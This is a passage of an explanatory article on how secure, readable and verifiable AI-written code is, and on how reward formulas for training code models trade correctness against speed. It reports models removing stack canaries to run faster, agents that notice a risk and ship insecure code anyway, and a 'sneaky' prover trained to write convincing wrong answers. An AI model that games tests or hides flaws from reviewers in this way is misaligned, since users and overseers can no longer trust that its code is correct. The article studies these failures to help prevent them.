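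Smaller models tended to do worse than flagships. The two differed significantly in nine of 22 comparisons, and the smaller model had the wider gap in eight of those nine. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the exception, with a narrower gap than the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Two weaknesses persisted in the code of almost every model. In log injection, a program copies a user's text into its log without removing line breaks, so an attacker can forge a separate entry. In HTTP response splitting, line breaks in the user's text let an attacker add to the reply that a web server sends. Removing the line breaks prevents both. Current models can do this, since GPT-5 avoided response splitting in more than half of its working programs, but its successor lost part of that gain.

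Some newer models also reintroduced flaws that older ones had avoided. GPT-4o's working programs never read past the end of a block of memory, but those of OpenAI's newest models sometimes did. Gemini 2.5 Pro's programs almost never let a number overflow its allotted space, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's had the highest rate of this flaw among the newest models. An improved average can hide such regressions, so a developer who changes models needs to check again for each type of weakness.

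Software libraries explain some of the differences between languages. When the task was to check a digital signature, 73% of working Go programs were insecure, but only 4% of Python ones were. Python's library requires the programmer to specify which signature algorithm to accept, and most of the insecure programs in other languages accepted algorithms they should have rejected. Python did worse than JavaScript when the task was to load structured data, because the Python task supplied an unsafe loader, which most programs used, while the JavaScript loader was safe by default. Supplying a safe tool may therefore improve security more than choosing a different model.

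CWEval has only one or two tasks for some types of weakness, so a regression may reflect an oddity of the task. It is also older than most of the models, which may have seen its tasks in training. That could exaggerate the improvement, but it can't explain why the two blind spots remain.

### When slowness is a vulnerability

The newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek regressed on a task that involved searching a text for a pattern, both supplied by the user. Earlier models wrote a plain text search, but the newer ones treated the pattern as a regular expression, a notation in which some characters have special meanings, such as "repeat the previous item one or more times".

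Many programs that match regular expressions try one way of dividing the text among the parts of the pattern and, if that fails, go back and try another. If a pattern repeats a group that itself contains a repetition, there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways to divide a run of n identical letters. A mismatch at the end can force the program to try all of them. At 10 million per second, trying the roughly 537 million ways to divide 30 letters would take 54 seconds, and 40 letters would take about 15 hours.

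An attacker who controls both the pattern and the text can therefore keep the server busy with one short request. The Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of security weaknesses, lists this under uncontrolled resource consumption. A plain search avoids the problem because its work grows at most with the length of the pattern times the length of the text. Speed tests on ordinary searches would not reveal the difference, since both versions answer almost instantly. The tester has to time the program on an input chosen to be slow.

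Making a program faster can also make it less secure. A reward for short running times would favour the Django password check that skipped the dummy calculation.

### From single functions to whole projects

CWEval tests models on short functions, but developers increasingly give larger jobs to coding agents, systems that let a model read files, run commands and revise its work. Agents may write an entire feature while the user checks only that it works, a practice known as vibe coding.

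BaxBench tasks require complete server programs. Santos de Moura and colleagues report that experts' attacks succeeded against about half of the programs that passed the benchmark's functional tests.

DualGauge has 307 tasks, each described only in ordinary language. The best of ten models, GPT-5, passed both the functional and the security tests on 14.8% of tasks in Python and on about 8% in C++ and JavaScript. These scores are low partly because the descriptions often don't specify the interface or output format. The program got one of these wrong in 14 of 15 functional failures that Patir and colleagues examined. In nine of ten failures to control hostile input, the program had a defence that looked reasonable but didn't cover the attack, such as an incomplete list of forbidden inputs.

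The SusVibes benchmark uses real Python projects in which human programmers introduced a vulnerability and later fixed it. Zhao and colleagues removed the feature containing the vulnerability and asked agents to write it again. They kept only tasks where the vulnerable original passed the functional tests but failed the security tests, and the fixed version passed both. The current version has 186 tasks. *Is AI Coding Safe?* (2026), from the security company Endor Labs, introduced a public leaderboard based on an earlier set of 200 tasks. Endor Labs first added safeguards against agents copying the fix from the project's version history.

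The Last Secure Code Benchmark, or LSCBench, turns each of 150 real vulnerabilities into three tasks: completing a function, writing a file and rebuilding a larger part of the project. Six agents passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks. Claude Fable 5 did best at writing code that was both working and secure, but it did so on only 25.1% of the tasks. It succeeded at all three sizes for 12% of the vulnerabilities.

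| Benchmark and system | Working | Working and secure | Gap (points) | Conditional vulnerability rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 66% | 28 | 30% |
| DualGauge (Python), GPT-5 | 38.6% | 14.8% | 23.8 | 62% |
| DualGauge (Python), GPT-5.4 in the agent Codex | 46.7% | 24.3% | 22.4 | 48% |
| SusVibes, Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent | 57.0% | 11.8% | 45.2 | 79% |
| SusVibes, GPT-5.4 in Codex | 62.6% | 17.3% | 45.3 | 72% |
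| SusVibes, Gemini 3.1 Pro in Cursor | 73.7% | 13.4% | 60.3 | 82% |
| LSCBench, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 89.1% | 24.7% | 64.4 | 72% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's working programs were insecure 30% of the time on CWEval but 82% on SusVibes. A good score on short functions therefore appears to be weak evidence of security in larger projects. These percentages don't estimate how much generated code is insecure in general, because the designers picked tasks where a security mistake was possible. Wu and colleagues also favoured vulnerabilities that needed long repairs in large projects.

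Results can also vary between runs of the same test. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers ran each combination of vulnerability and set-up three times. In 22% of the combinations, the agent wrote secure code on some runs and insecure code on others. For SusVibes, Endor Labs' *Agent Security League* reports that the share of programs that both work and are secure has a standard deviation of about 3.4 points between runs, measured on 20 tasks. The difference between the 17.3% and 13.4% in the table may therefore be due to chance.

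### Lack of ability or lack of attention

Insecure code would be easier to fix if models could already write secure code when asked. Wu and colleagues tested whether they can by adding one sentence to every LSCBench task, asking for code that was secure as well as functional. The share of GPT-5.6 Sol's programs that both worked and were secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, while the share that worked fell by only 1.5 points. Two other models gained 16 and 17 points in working and secure programs, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only one. The first three could evidently write much safer code than they did by default, but even with the added sentence, most of their programs failed to be both working and secure.

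Zhao and colleagues had less success on SusVibes with Claude 4 Sonnet. When they told the agent which type of weakness to avoid, the share of programs that both worked and were secure rose from 11.8% to 15.1%. When the agent had to identify likely weaknesses itself, that share rose to 14.5%, but the share that worked, secure or not, fell from 57% to 50%. Their baseline already included a general security reminder, so these smaller gains don't contradict the LSCBench result.

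Agents sometimes notice a security risk and deliver insecure code anyway. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* found this in 90 of 434 runs that triggered a vulnerability. *SecureVibe* (2026) compares working solutions by GPT-5.6 Sol on SusVibes and reports that the secure ones more often involved planning and testing for the specific vulnerability. Extra effort alone seems to matter less, since the secure and insecure working solutions on LSCBench usually took about the same number of steps.

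How often agents write working, secure code depends on the type of flaw too. Across the six agents on LSCBench, 34% of attempts at memory-safety tasks produced code that was working and secure, compared with fewer than 1% of attempts at tasks about exposing private information. Wu and colleagues point out that a bounds check is part of writing the code well, whereas a rule about which data to withhold may not be visible in the code. They suggest that training agents to pass tests could be responsible, but their data can't confirm this because they didn't compare models trained with and without rewards for passing tests.

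Tests in SWE-bench Verified penalised models for omitting behaviour that the task never mentioned, and LSCBench does something similar by design. This is fair for injection, since any shop would want its queries protected from tampering. It is less fair when a secure solution depends on a policy the agent cannot learn. A failure may then reflect a missing requirement more than careless programming.

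### Whether models have become smarter but not safer

*Smarter, but Not Safer*, the 2026 study by Cannavale and colleagues that introduced the gap, tested four versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama on CWEval. GPT's gap at one attempt fell from 0.360 to 0.144, and Claude's also narrowed significantly, so the title fits only Llama. The later study by Santos de Moura and colleagues further weakens the title's claim. All seven model families in that study became more likely to write code that is both working and secure, and the five with published parameters also narrowed their gaps.

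The claim holds up better on larger projects. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro wrote more programs that were both working and secure than Gemini 2.5 Pro did in all three agent systems. In OpenHands, the share of such programs rose from 8.1% to 10.8%. But the share of all working programs rose much more, from 19.9% to 50.5%, so the conditional vulnerability rate, the share of working programs that were insecure, rose from 59% to 79%. Some of this increase may come from harder tasks that only the newer model could solve. But on tasks that all the tested models solved, Gemini 3 Pro's programs were secure less often on average than Gemini 2.5 Pro's (21.4% against 30.4%), although they were secure more often in SWE-agent.

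Endor Labs, which sells security products, concludes from its leaderboard that agents are not getting better at writing safe code. Its *AI Code Security Benchmark* lists Gemini 2.5 Pro with 20.7% working programs and 4.5% that were both working and secure. Gemini 3.1 Pro, in a different agent system, reached 73.7% and 13.4%. The newer combination produced secure solutions about three times as often, but the share of working programs with vulnerabilities stayed at about 80%.

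This kind of progress can increase the danger for someone who accepts whatever passes the functional tests, because a program that doesn't work rarely reaches customers. By the OpenHands figures, 100 requests would produce about 12 working but insecure programs from the older Gemini model and about 40 from the newer one. Kadam likewise reports that leading agents write working but insecure code on about four in ten SusVibes tasks.

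## Judging a passing program that people cannot read

People who read Copilot's programs found far more of the flaws than a static analyser did, but reading helps only if the reader can follow the program. Program 4 for the shop passes the same five tests as the other three, but it does its matching in inline assembly. Many experienced C programmers can't read inline assembly fluently, so they could miss the program's fault, which would be obvious in C.

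### What a compiler knows about inline assembly

A processor carries out very simple instructions, such as copying a number from memory into a register (a storage slot inside the processor) or adding the numbers in two registers. Assembly language gives each kind of instruction a short name. Programmers normally write in a language like C and let the compiler produce the instructions. With inline assembly, they write some of the instructions themselves, as text inside the C program.

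*Extended Asm*, a page in the manual for the widely used C compiler GCC, gives an example of two assembly instructions that copy one variable into another and add 1. After the instructions, the programmer declares which variables they read, which they write, and which other registers or memory they change. GCC depends on these declarations because it doesn't parse the instructions. It counts them to estimate their size, but it has no information about what they do or whether they are valid.

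The compiler therefore can't warn about a mistake in the instructions, and a mistake in the declarations can lead it to break the surrounding code. *Interface Compliance of Inline Assembly* (Recoules, Lemerre and colleagues, 2021) describes a function whose instructions overwrote a register that the declarations listed only as an input. The compiler could assume that the register still held its old value and reuse that value. Another fault in the same function caused crashes with Clang but not with GCC, because only Clang would choose a particular register to hold an address. Tests on the GCC version would not have revealed this fault.

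Recoules and colleagues built a tool that checks whether the declarations in inline assembly match its instructions. They ran it on 2,656 pieces of inline assembly from 202 packages of Debian, a Linux distribution, and found 986 significant mismatches in 54 packages, including major projects. A mismatch can stay hidden for years, until a compiler update changes which registers are used. The tool checks only the declarations, so code that passes may still compute the wrong result.

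Inline assembly also ties a program to one family of processors. Instructions for the x86 processors in most servers and PCs don't run on the ARM processors in phones, so the shop would need a second version for phones. An analyser that understands only C treats the comparison as a piece of text. To follow a customer's name through it, the analyser would also need a model of the processor. Even the earlier verification methods for mixed C and assembly that Recoules and colleagues discuss assumed that the declarations were right.

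### How Program 4 confuses two customers

Suppose the shop stores each name in 64 bytes, one per character, and fills the unused bytes with zeros. Program 4 compares two names in three steps:

1. It loads the first 16 bytes of each name into a register that holds exactly 16 bytes.
2. It compares the two registers byte by byte, with a single instruction.
3. It reports a match if all 16 pairs of bytes are equal.

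A name shorter than 16 characters leaves at least one zero within the first 16 bytes, so the comparison detects any difference between two such names, including a difference in length. Program 4 therefore gives the correct result for every pair of names this short, including every pair in the test suite.

"Christopher Robins" and "Christopher Robinson" both begin with the 16 characters "Christopher Robi". Program 4 treats them as the same customer and gives one of them the other's orders. This is a wrong answer and a breach of privacy. An attacker could cause it by registering under a name that begins like someone else's.

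Code coverage would not have revealed the fault. The comparison has no branches, so a single test executes every instruction in it. The fault is that instructions are missing, and coverage measures only existing code. Random tests with long names would not have helped much either, because two random strings of lower-case letters and spaces share their first 16 characters about once in 8 × 10²² pairs.

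A C programmer could make the same mistake by writing `memcmp(a, b, 16)`, which compares 16 bytes. But the 16 is visible in that call, so a reviewer is likely to ask what happens to longer names. The assembly version may not contain the number, because the size of the register implies it.

### Training a model to write faster assembly

In *SuperCoder*, Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained a language model for superoptimisation, the search for the fastest program that behaves the same as a given one. The model receives a C program and the assembly that GCC produces from it at -O3, its highest optimisation level, and has to write faster assembly. It produces whole assembly programs, which are just as hard to review as inline pieces.

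The dataset has 8,072 programs from programming contests, 7,872 for training and 200 for evaluation. The assembly averages about 130 lines, and each program has about nine tests, which the model doesn't see. Many contest submissions are wrong, so Wei and colleagues ran each original program to get the expected outputs. A rewrite therefore counts as "correct" if it matches the original on the tests, including any mistakes the original makes.

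If P is GCC's version, P′ is the rewrite and t is the running time on the tests, the reward is:

- 0 if P′ doesn't compile or fails any test
- t(P) / t(P′) if P′ passes every test

A rewrite that takes half the time gets a reward of 2, and an unchanged copy of GCC's version gets about 1. So a risky change that would double the speed has a higher expected reward than copying if it has more than a 50% chance of passing.

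Wei and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small model with published parameters. They count a rewrite as a speedup of 1 if it fails a test or runs slower than GCC's version, since a user could use GCC's version instead.

| Model | Passes all tests | Average speedup over gcc -O3 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, before training | 61.4% | 1.10 |
| The same model, imitating its own best-of-8 samples | 92.5% | 1.39 |
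| SuperCoder, after reinforcement learning | 95.0% | 1.46 |
| Claude Opus 4, without extra training | 51.5% | 1.43 |

At least three-quarters of SuperCoder's speedups were about 1.17 or more, whereas at most about a quarter of the original model's attempts were measurably faster than GCC's code. SuperCoder therefore didn't reach 95% simply by copying GCC's version more often. Keeping the fastest passing rewrite out of eight, known as best-of-8 sampling, raised its average speedup to 1.93. It still depends on the compiler. When Wei and colleagues gave it only the C program, none of its output compiled.

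The tests for the 200 evaluation programs execute 96.2% of the lines and 87.3% of the branches on average. Wei and colleagues say this reduces the risk of undetected errors, which is true for code that the tests execute. But about one branch in eight goes untested, and the figures describe only the programs in the dataset. A new rewrite may have different branches from the original or, like Program 4, lack a branch that it needs.

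Roughly a quarter of the Claude Opus 4 rewrites that passed the tests had lost their stack canary, a value that the compiler places in memory to protect the address a function will return to. The function checks this value before returning. If an overlong input has overwritten it, the program stops instead of jumping to an address that an attacker may have chosen. The check never triggers on ordinary inputs, so removing it saves a few instructions without changing the outputs. A reward for speed on ordinary tests would therefore favour the unprotected version. Tests are better at catching careless removals. GPT-4o often left out only the code that sets up the canary, which could make the program crash.

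A pass therefore establishes that a rewrite gives the same outputs as the original on about nine inputs. Wei (2026), the lead author of SuperCoder, makes a similar point about it in his doctoral thesis, *Language Models for Program Reasoning and Optimization*, writing that such assembly "lacks correctness guarantees" and needs better verification. The 5% of rewrites that fail a test do little harm, because the user can discard them. How many of the other 95% would fail on an untested input is unknown, but the number could be substantial, to judge by a related field. Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, cite an audit of graphics-processor programs that an optimisation system had accepted. The audit found correctness failures in 39.5% of them.

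### Proving that two programs agree

An equivalence checker tries to determine whether two programs give the same result on every input. A common method is to translate both programs into logical formulas and give them to an SMT solver, a tool that searches for values that make a formula true. The solver looks for an input on which the results differ. If it finds one, the programs are not equivalent, and the user can study that input. If it proves that no such input exists, the programs are equivalent.

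Program 4 takes two names of 64 bytes each, or 1,024 bits in total. Its result differs from that of an ordinary comparison when the names have the same first 16 bytes but differ somewhere after them. The solver could find such a pair almost immediately, without anyone having to suspect beforehand that the number 16 mattered. If Program 4 compared all four 16-byte blocks, the solver could prove it correct for all 2¹⁰²⁴ possible pairs.

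Loops make this much harder, because each pass adds another copy of the loop's instructions to the formula. In one of Wei's examples, Claude Opus 4 replaced a loop that counts the 1s in a 64-bit number with a single processor instruction. That loop can run at most 64 times, so a checker can write out every pass. But a loop over the shop's orders has no fixed limit, so the checker can examine, say, the first 100 passes and establish nothing about the rest, or it can look for a loop invariant, a statement that is true before and after every pass.

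Wei's thesis illustrates this with a loop in which x starts at 10 and increases by 7 on each pass. The aim is to prove that x is not 700 when the loop ends, however long it runs. A useful invariant is that x leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, since 700 leaves a remainder of 0. "x is positive" is also an invariant, but it doesn't rule out 700. No method can find a useful invariant for every loop, so Wei has a language model suggest one. A verifier then checks that the suggestion is true and that the result follows from it, so a bad suggestion wastes time but can't lead to a false proof.

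Memory also causes difficulties, because two addresses may refer to the same place. Suppose one program adds the number at address q to the number at address p twice, and another adds double the number at q to the number at p. The results agree if p and q refer to different places, but if they refer to the same place and it holds 1, the first program produces 4 and the second produces 3. A checker has to rule out or allow for every such overlap.

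These difficulties have mostly limited automatic proofs to small pieces of code. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* (2026) describes STOKE, a well-known superoptimiser from 2013 that searches for faster loop-free x86 code. According to *Super-Analysis for Aggressive yet Scalable Compiler Optimization* (2026), superoptimisers can take hours even on short stretches of code. Wei and colleagues used tests because the existing checkers for assembly couldn't handle the loops and branches in their programs.

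A rewritten program can be proved equivalent to the original even if the rewrite removed a stack canary. This happens when the formulas in the proof describe only the results on ordinary inputs. An equivalent rewrite also keeps any bugs in the original.

### Later attempts to verify optimised code

Work since SuperCoder has come closer to verifying assembly that a model wrote, but with weaker checks or in other languages. In *AsmEvo* (2026), an agent edits assembly for AMD graphics processors. The system compares the edited program with the original by running both, which is still testing.

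In *s2n-bignum-bench*, Rao, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can write the proofs, using 2,284 statements from the verification of a cryptographic library that Amazon uses. Experts wrote the library's assembly by hand and proved it correct. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex proved 5.3% of the statements at high reasoning effort and 4.4% at medium effort, which Rao and colleagues call an initial baseline. The model had one attempt at each statement, without access to a shell or the web, so an agent that could try a proof and read the error messages would probably do better.

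Ye and colleagues had agents write a faster version of a function together with a proof that it always gives the same result as the original. They worked in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs, in which a small trusted program checks every proof. The agents succeeded on 156 of 189 functions. The median speedup was a modest 1.12 times, but some agents replaced a very slow algorithm with a much better one. On 17 applications that the researchers had translated into Lean, the proved rewrites made 47 of 51 usage scenarios faster, and the average speedup across all 51 was 1.12 times. The proofs don't cover the translation from languages such as C, which the researchers checked with tests.

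Ye and colleagues also describe a way to use a fast method that works only for some inputs. The program checks whether the input is one of those and, if not, runs the original code. This would repair Program 4, which would use the fast comparison if both names are shorter than 16 characters and an ordinary one otherwise. The proof would then need to cover the assembly only for short names, which it handles correctly. The check takes a little time, but the shop would keep most of the speed if most of its customers have short names.

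### When low-level code is a reasonable choice

Speed is the usual reason to write assembly, and an average gain of 46% over a mature compiler would matter to anyone who runs the same code billions of times. Security can be another. *Secure Optimization Through Opaque Observations* (Vu, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) explains that compilers preserve a program's output but may remove protective steps that don't affect it.

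A function may store a secret key in memory and fill that memory with zeros before it ends. The program never reads the zeros, so the compiler may treat writing them as wasted work and delete the step. The key then stays in memory, where an attacker may find it. Compilers may also take code that programmers designed to run in the same time for every input and replace it with a faster version that has branches. The running time can then reveal the secret.

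Inline assembly can prevent the deletion in GCC. The programmer adds an assembly statement after the step that writes the zeros. The statement contains no instructions, but it declares that it uses the key's address and may access any memory. The keyword `volatile` prevents GCC from discarding the statement. GCC has no information about what the statement does beyond this declaration, so it must allow for the possibility that the statement might read the zeros, and it keeps the step that writes them. The compiler's lack of information protects the key here, although it hid the fault in Program 4. Vu and colleagues warn that defences based on such side effects are error-prone and depend on the compiler, so security engineers still inspect the resulting machine code.

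Amazon's cryptographic library is a good example of using assembly as a documented choice. The library needs to be fast, and human experts wrote a precise mathematical statement of what each routine must do. A machine-checked proof shows that the code meets that statement, so a reviewer can read the statement without understanding every instruction. The proof still relies on an accurate model of the processor.

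Few projects have time for that much work, but a developer can ask for part of it. Before accepting assembly from a model, the developer should have a measurement showing that the speed matters, a readable version that does the same job, and a written account of which inputs the fast version accepts. Program 4 has none of these. If its documentation limited names to 15 characters and the database enforced the limit, the comparison would be correct. Without a documented and enforced limit, the fact that people can't read the program is a defect even if nobody ever finds the two Christophers, because a reviewer has no practical way to tell that the code is safe to use.

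### Ordinary code that maintainers reject

Code in an ordinary language can also pass its tests and still be hard to maintain. It may repeat existing functions or ignore the project's conventions, which slows later changes. In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study on how often maintainers would accept code that passes its tests.

Four maintainers reviewed 296 changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified problems in the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The changes came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main analysis used changes that had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers accepted each change or asked for revisions, without being told whether a person or a model had written it.

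They also reviewed 47 of the original human-written changes, which the projects had accepted years before, and accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers evidently disagree, or standards shift, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Roughly half of the agents' passing changes would not have been accepted.

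The maintainers gave one of three main reasons for each rejection. Only some rejections were for poor code quality, such as wordy code or a failure to follow the project's standards. The others were for changes that didn't properly solve the problem or that broke code elsewhere in the project, which are errors in correctness that the tests missed. The mix of reasons varied between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models in this respect.

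The agents had a single attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after review, so METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human-written changes. But METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. Acceptance seemed to improve 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but this result was weak and depended on which models METR included. The models studied are now about a year old or older, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

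### Whether readability can be scored

The simplest measures count features of the text, such as function length, branches or style warnings. They are easy to compute and repeatable, but they measure readability only indirectly. A tool that counts branches in C would find none inside Program 4's assembly and might rate it simpler than a readable loop. A model could also improve its score by splitting a clear function into many small ones. A language model can also rate the code. Kadam's comparison used both warnings and such ratings, but neither shows whether a person could find a mistake in the code.

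A more direct measure is how well people perform a task that requires understanding the program. An evaluator could plant small faults in it, as in mutation testing, and count how many a reviewer finds in ten minutes. If reviewers found 16 of 20 faults in a C version and 5 of 20 in an assembly version, the difference would show how much protection the shop loses by choosing assembly. The evaluator could also time how long a programmer takes to make a specified change. These measurements are too slow and expensive for every program in a training run, but they could show whether a cheaper score is accurate. They would need a human baseline like METR's, because reviewers in that study rejected almost a third of the code that people had written.

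In 2024, researchers at OpenAI found that rewarding a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems could make its written solutions harder to follow. To make solutions easier to check, they used prover-verifier training, in which a small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A stronger model, the prover, plays two roles. In the "helpful" role, it learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts. In the "sneaky" role, it learns to write incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts, which gives the verifier practice at detecting convincing mistakes. As training progressed, people with limited time became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions but less accurate at judging the sneaky ones.

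A developer could try the same with code by having a small model, the verifier, read each program without running it and predict whether it works. A correct C program would then tend to score higher than a correct assembly program that the verifier couldn't follow. But the verifier must be trained on reliable examples of right and wrong solutions, and while school mathematics problems have known answers, programs usually have only their tests. If the shop's five tests were the standard, Program 4 would count as correct and the verifier would learn to accept it.

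## Combining correctness, speed and security in one reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model to increase a single number, so a developer who has measured a program's correctness, speed and security has to combine the measurements into one reward. Even with the same starting model, problems and timing data, training with one formula can produce a model that writes fast, correct programs, while training with another produces one whose programs are never correct.

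### Five formulas and one example

Let c be the share of tests that a program passes, s its speed score and v its security score, all between 0 and 1. The developer has five basic options:

- **Weighted sum:** R = w₁c + w₂s + w₃v, where the weights add up to 1.
- **Gate:** R = 0 if the program fails any test, and otherwise R depends on s and v. A gate is a condition that must hold before any other score counts.
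- **Product:** R = c × s × v.
- **Separate tasks:** R = c on some training problems, and R = s or R = v on others.
- **Constraint with a threshold:** R = 1 if c = 1, s is at least s₀ and v is at least v₀, and otherwise R = 0.

Leaving security aside, suppose a fast program passes 60% of the tests and has a speed score of 1.0, while a correct program passes all of them and has a speed score of 0.4.

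| Formula | Fast program | Correct program |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum with equal weights | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Product | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Gate, then the speed score | 0 | 0.4 |
| Threshold with s₀ = 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate tasks | 0.6 for correctness, 1.0 for speed | 1.0 for correctness, 0.4 for speed |

The weighted sum gives the fast program the higher reward, although it fails 40% of the tests. The product does too, because c is still well above zero, but the gate gives that program the lower reward.

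A weight above 0.6 on correctness would also put the correct program first. But the weight would have to exceed 0.86 if the fast program passed 90% of the tests, and 0.98 if it passed 99%, which would leave almost no weight for speed. The developer can avoid this by setting c to 1 if the program passes every test and to 0 otherwise. Any weight above 0.5 then ranks every correct program above every wrong one. However, when a model writes only wrong programs for a problem, the sum still gives the fastest of them the highest reward, and training makes programs like it more likely. Masud and colleagues advise against sums in which other scores can offset failed tests, although fixed sums are common in the papers they survey.

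A threshold has the opposite weakness, because the correct program in the example is too slow to qualify and earns no more than the wrong one. The same thing happens when a developer multiplies pass-or-fail scores for correctness, speed and security, since a single zero makes the product zero. A model that has just learned to solve a hard problem slowly then gets no reward for doing so. A milder gate gives wrong programs 0 and every correct program a base reward, as in R = 1 + s, so the correct program in the example would earn 1.4.

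### Why sparse, noisy and correlated rewards disturb training

Most of the experiments on this question use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common form of the group comparison that Masud and colleagues describe. GRPO gives each program i an advantage, which determines how far the update raises or lowers its probability:

A_i = (R_i − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R + ε)

The mean and standard deviation are calculated over the programs in the group, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. In the earlier example, where two of eight programs passed, the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing program has an advantage of 1.73 and each failing one has an advantage of −0.58.

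Sparse rewards are a problem because the model learns nothing from a group in which every program earns the same reward. Suppose 30% of a model's programs are correct, but only 2% are correct, fast and secure. With 16 programs per group, nearly every group contains a correct program, but 72% of groups contain none that meets all three conditions. If only programs that meet all three earn a reward, the model learns nothing from those groups.

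Noise is a problem because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which can make a meaningless difference in speed count as much as the difference between right and wrong. Suppose four correct programs are equally fast, but noise raises one program's speed score from 0.50 to 0.52. Its advantage is 1.73, the same as for a program that passed when three-quarters of its group failed.

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation*, suspect that this amplification explains a pattern in their results. They trained a 7B model (7 billion parameters) separately with GRPO and with RLOO, a method that compares each program's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. GRPO improved the code's speed sooner, but correctness declined noticeably after five to ten episodes. RLOO preserved correctness better.

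Correlated rewards change the size of the update. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) point out in *CorrGRPO* that the variance of a summed reward includes the covariance of every pair of its parts. Two parts that rise and fall together increase the standard deviation, which shrinks a given program's advantage. A part with a large scale can also dominate the variance. In their example, two of three parts are strongly correlated, but the third accounts for 91% of the variance of the sum and so largely determines the size of the update. Their method instead divides by the square root of the summed correlations between the parts (plus ε), which don't depend on scale. It doesn't change the numerator, so the weights in the reward keep their meaning.

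### Training on timed programs at Meta and Inria

*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison of reward formulas. The researchers, at Meta and the French institute Inria, built DMC-Optim, a set of programming-contest problems with added tests that run long enough to separate fast programs from slow ones. They trained models on 1,000 problems and evaluated them on 302 others. The basic score required a program to be correct, and the stricter scores also required it to rank among the fastest 50%, 30% or 10% of human solutions.

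They first tried giving correct programs a higher reward the faster they ran. With the original tests, which ran for an average of 0.088 seconds, this made almost no difference to Qwen 2.5 7B. With the longer tests, 21.7% of its programs were both correct and in the fastest half, compared with 20.6% after training for correctness alone on the same tests. But the share of programs that were correct was lower, at 43.1% instead of 46.9%. Judging by the variation between repeated training runs, the gain of 1.1 points could be chance, but the loss of 3.8 points probably isn't.

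Chambon and colleagues then ranked each program against human solutions on every test and built several rewards from its average rank. The table gives the results for Qwen 2.5 7B after 10,000 training steps.

| Reward | Correct | Correct and in fastest 50% | Correct and in fastest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 46.9% | 20.6% | 9.3% |
| Threshold: correct and in the top 30% | 46.2% | 31.3% | 19.1% |
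| Gate, then pass-or-fail speed | 47.6% | 29.8% | 17.8% |
| Gate, then continuous speed score | 47.6% | 24.3% | 12.7% |
| Weighted sum with pass-or-fail speed | 35.8% | 25.4% | 15.1% |
| Separate tasks with pass-or-fail speed | 30.3% | 21.8% | 13.6% |
| Speed only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The threshold and the gates made programs faster without a clear loss of correctness. The weighted sum lowered correctness by 11 points, which Chambon and colleagues attribute to fast but wrong programs receiving part of the reward. Separate tasks did even worse, and rewarding speed alone destroyed the model's ability to write correct programs.

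A continuous score worked worse than pass or fail, probably because much of the extra information it contained was timing noise. A program that moves from the 25th percentile to the 22nd by luck gets no extra reward under a 30% threshold, but it gets a little more under a continuous score.

The threshold must also suit the model. When Chambon and colleagues only required programs to rank in the top 80%, the share of programs that were correct and in the fastest half fell from 31.3% to 22.9%. When they instead stopped programs that exceeded a time limit based on human solutions to the same test, correctness dropped by roughly 17% to 27%, and so many groups had identical rewards that they ended these runs early.

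They also adapted GRPO, subtracting the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so that small timing errors weren't magnified. They sampled 16 programs per problem and trained on larger batches, which improved some of the speed results by more than a third. They discarded rewards more than 30 training steps old, because the state of the computers that timed the programs could have changed.

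Even with these precautions, 40% to 50% of groups could have identical rewards at the start of a training run with a 7B model. But a speed requirement doesn't always make the signal sparser. Meta's CWM, a stronger model with 32 billion parameters, solved some problems on every attempt, so it learned nothing from those problems when the reward was for correctness alone. Adding the speed threshold gave those programs different rewards, and the share of batches skipped in training fell by 10%.

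### Whether correctness survives in larger models

The speed gains carried over to larger models. After correctness-only training on the original tests, 30.7% of CWM's programs were both correct and in the fastest half. With the 30% threshold, that share was 50.4%, while total correctness stayed at about 70%. Some of the gain came from better tests, since correctness-only training on the improved tests raised the share to 35.6%, with 71.5% of programs correct overall.

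The choice of baseline matters more for Qwen 2.5 32B. Its correctness with the threshold was 55.7%, compared with 54.8% after training on the original tests and 60.0% after training for correctness alone on the improved tests. Relative to the second baseline, the threshold appears to have lowered correctness by about 4 points. A gate followed by a speed score in coarse steps kept correctness at 59.6%, but fewer programs were both correct and in the fastest half (36.3%, compared with 39.6% for the threshold). A developer who cares most about correctness might reasonably prefer the gate for this model.

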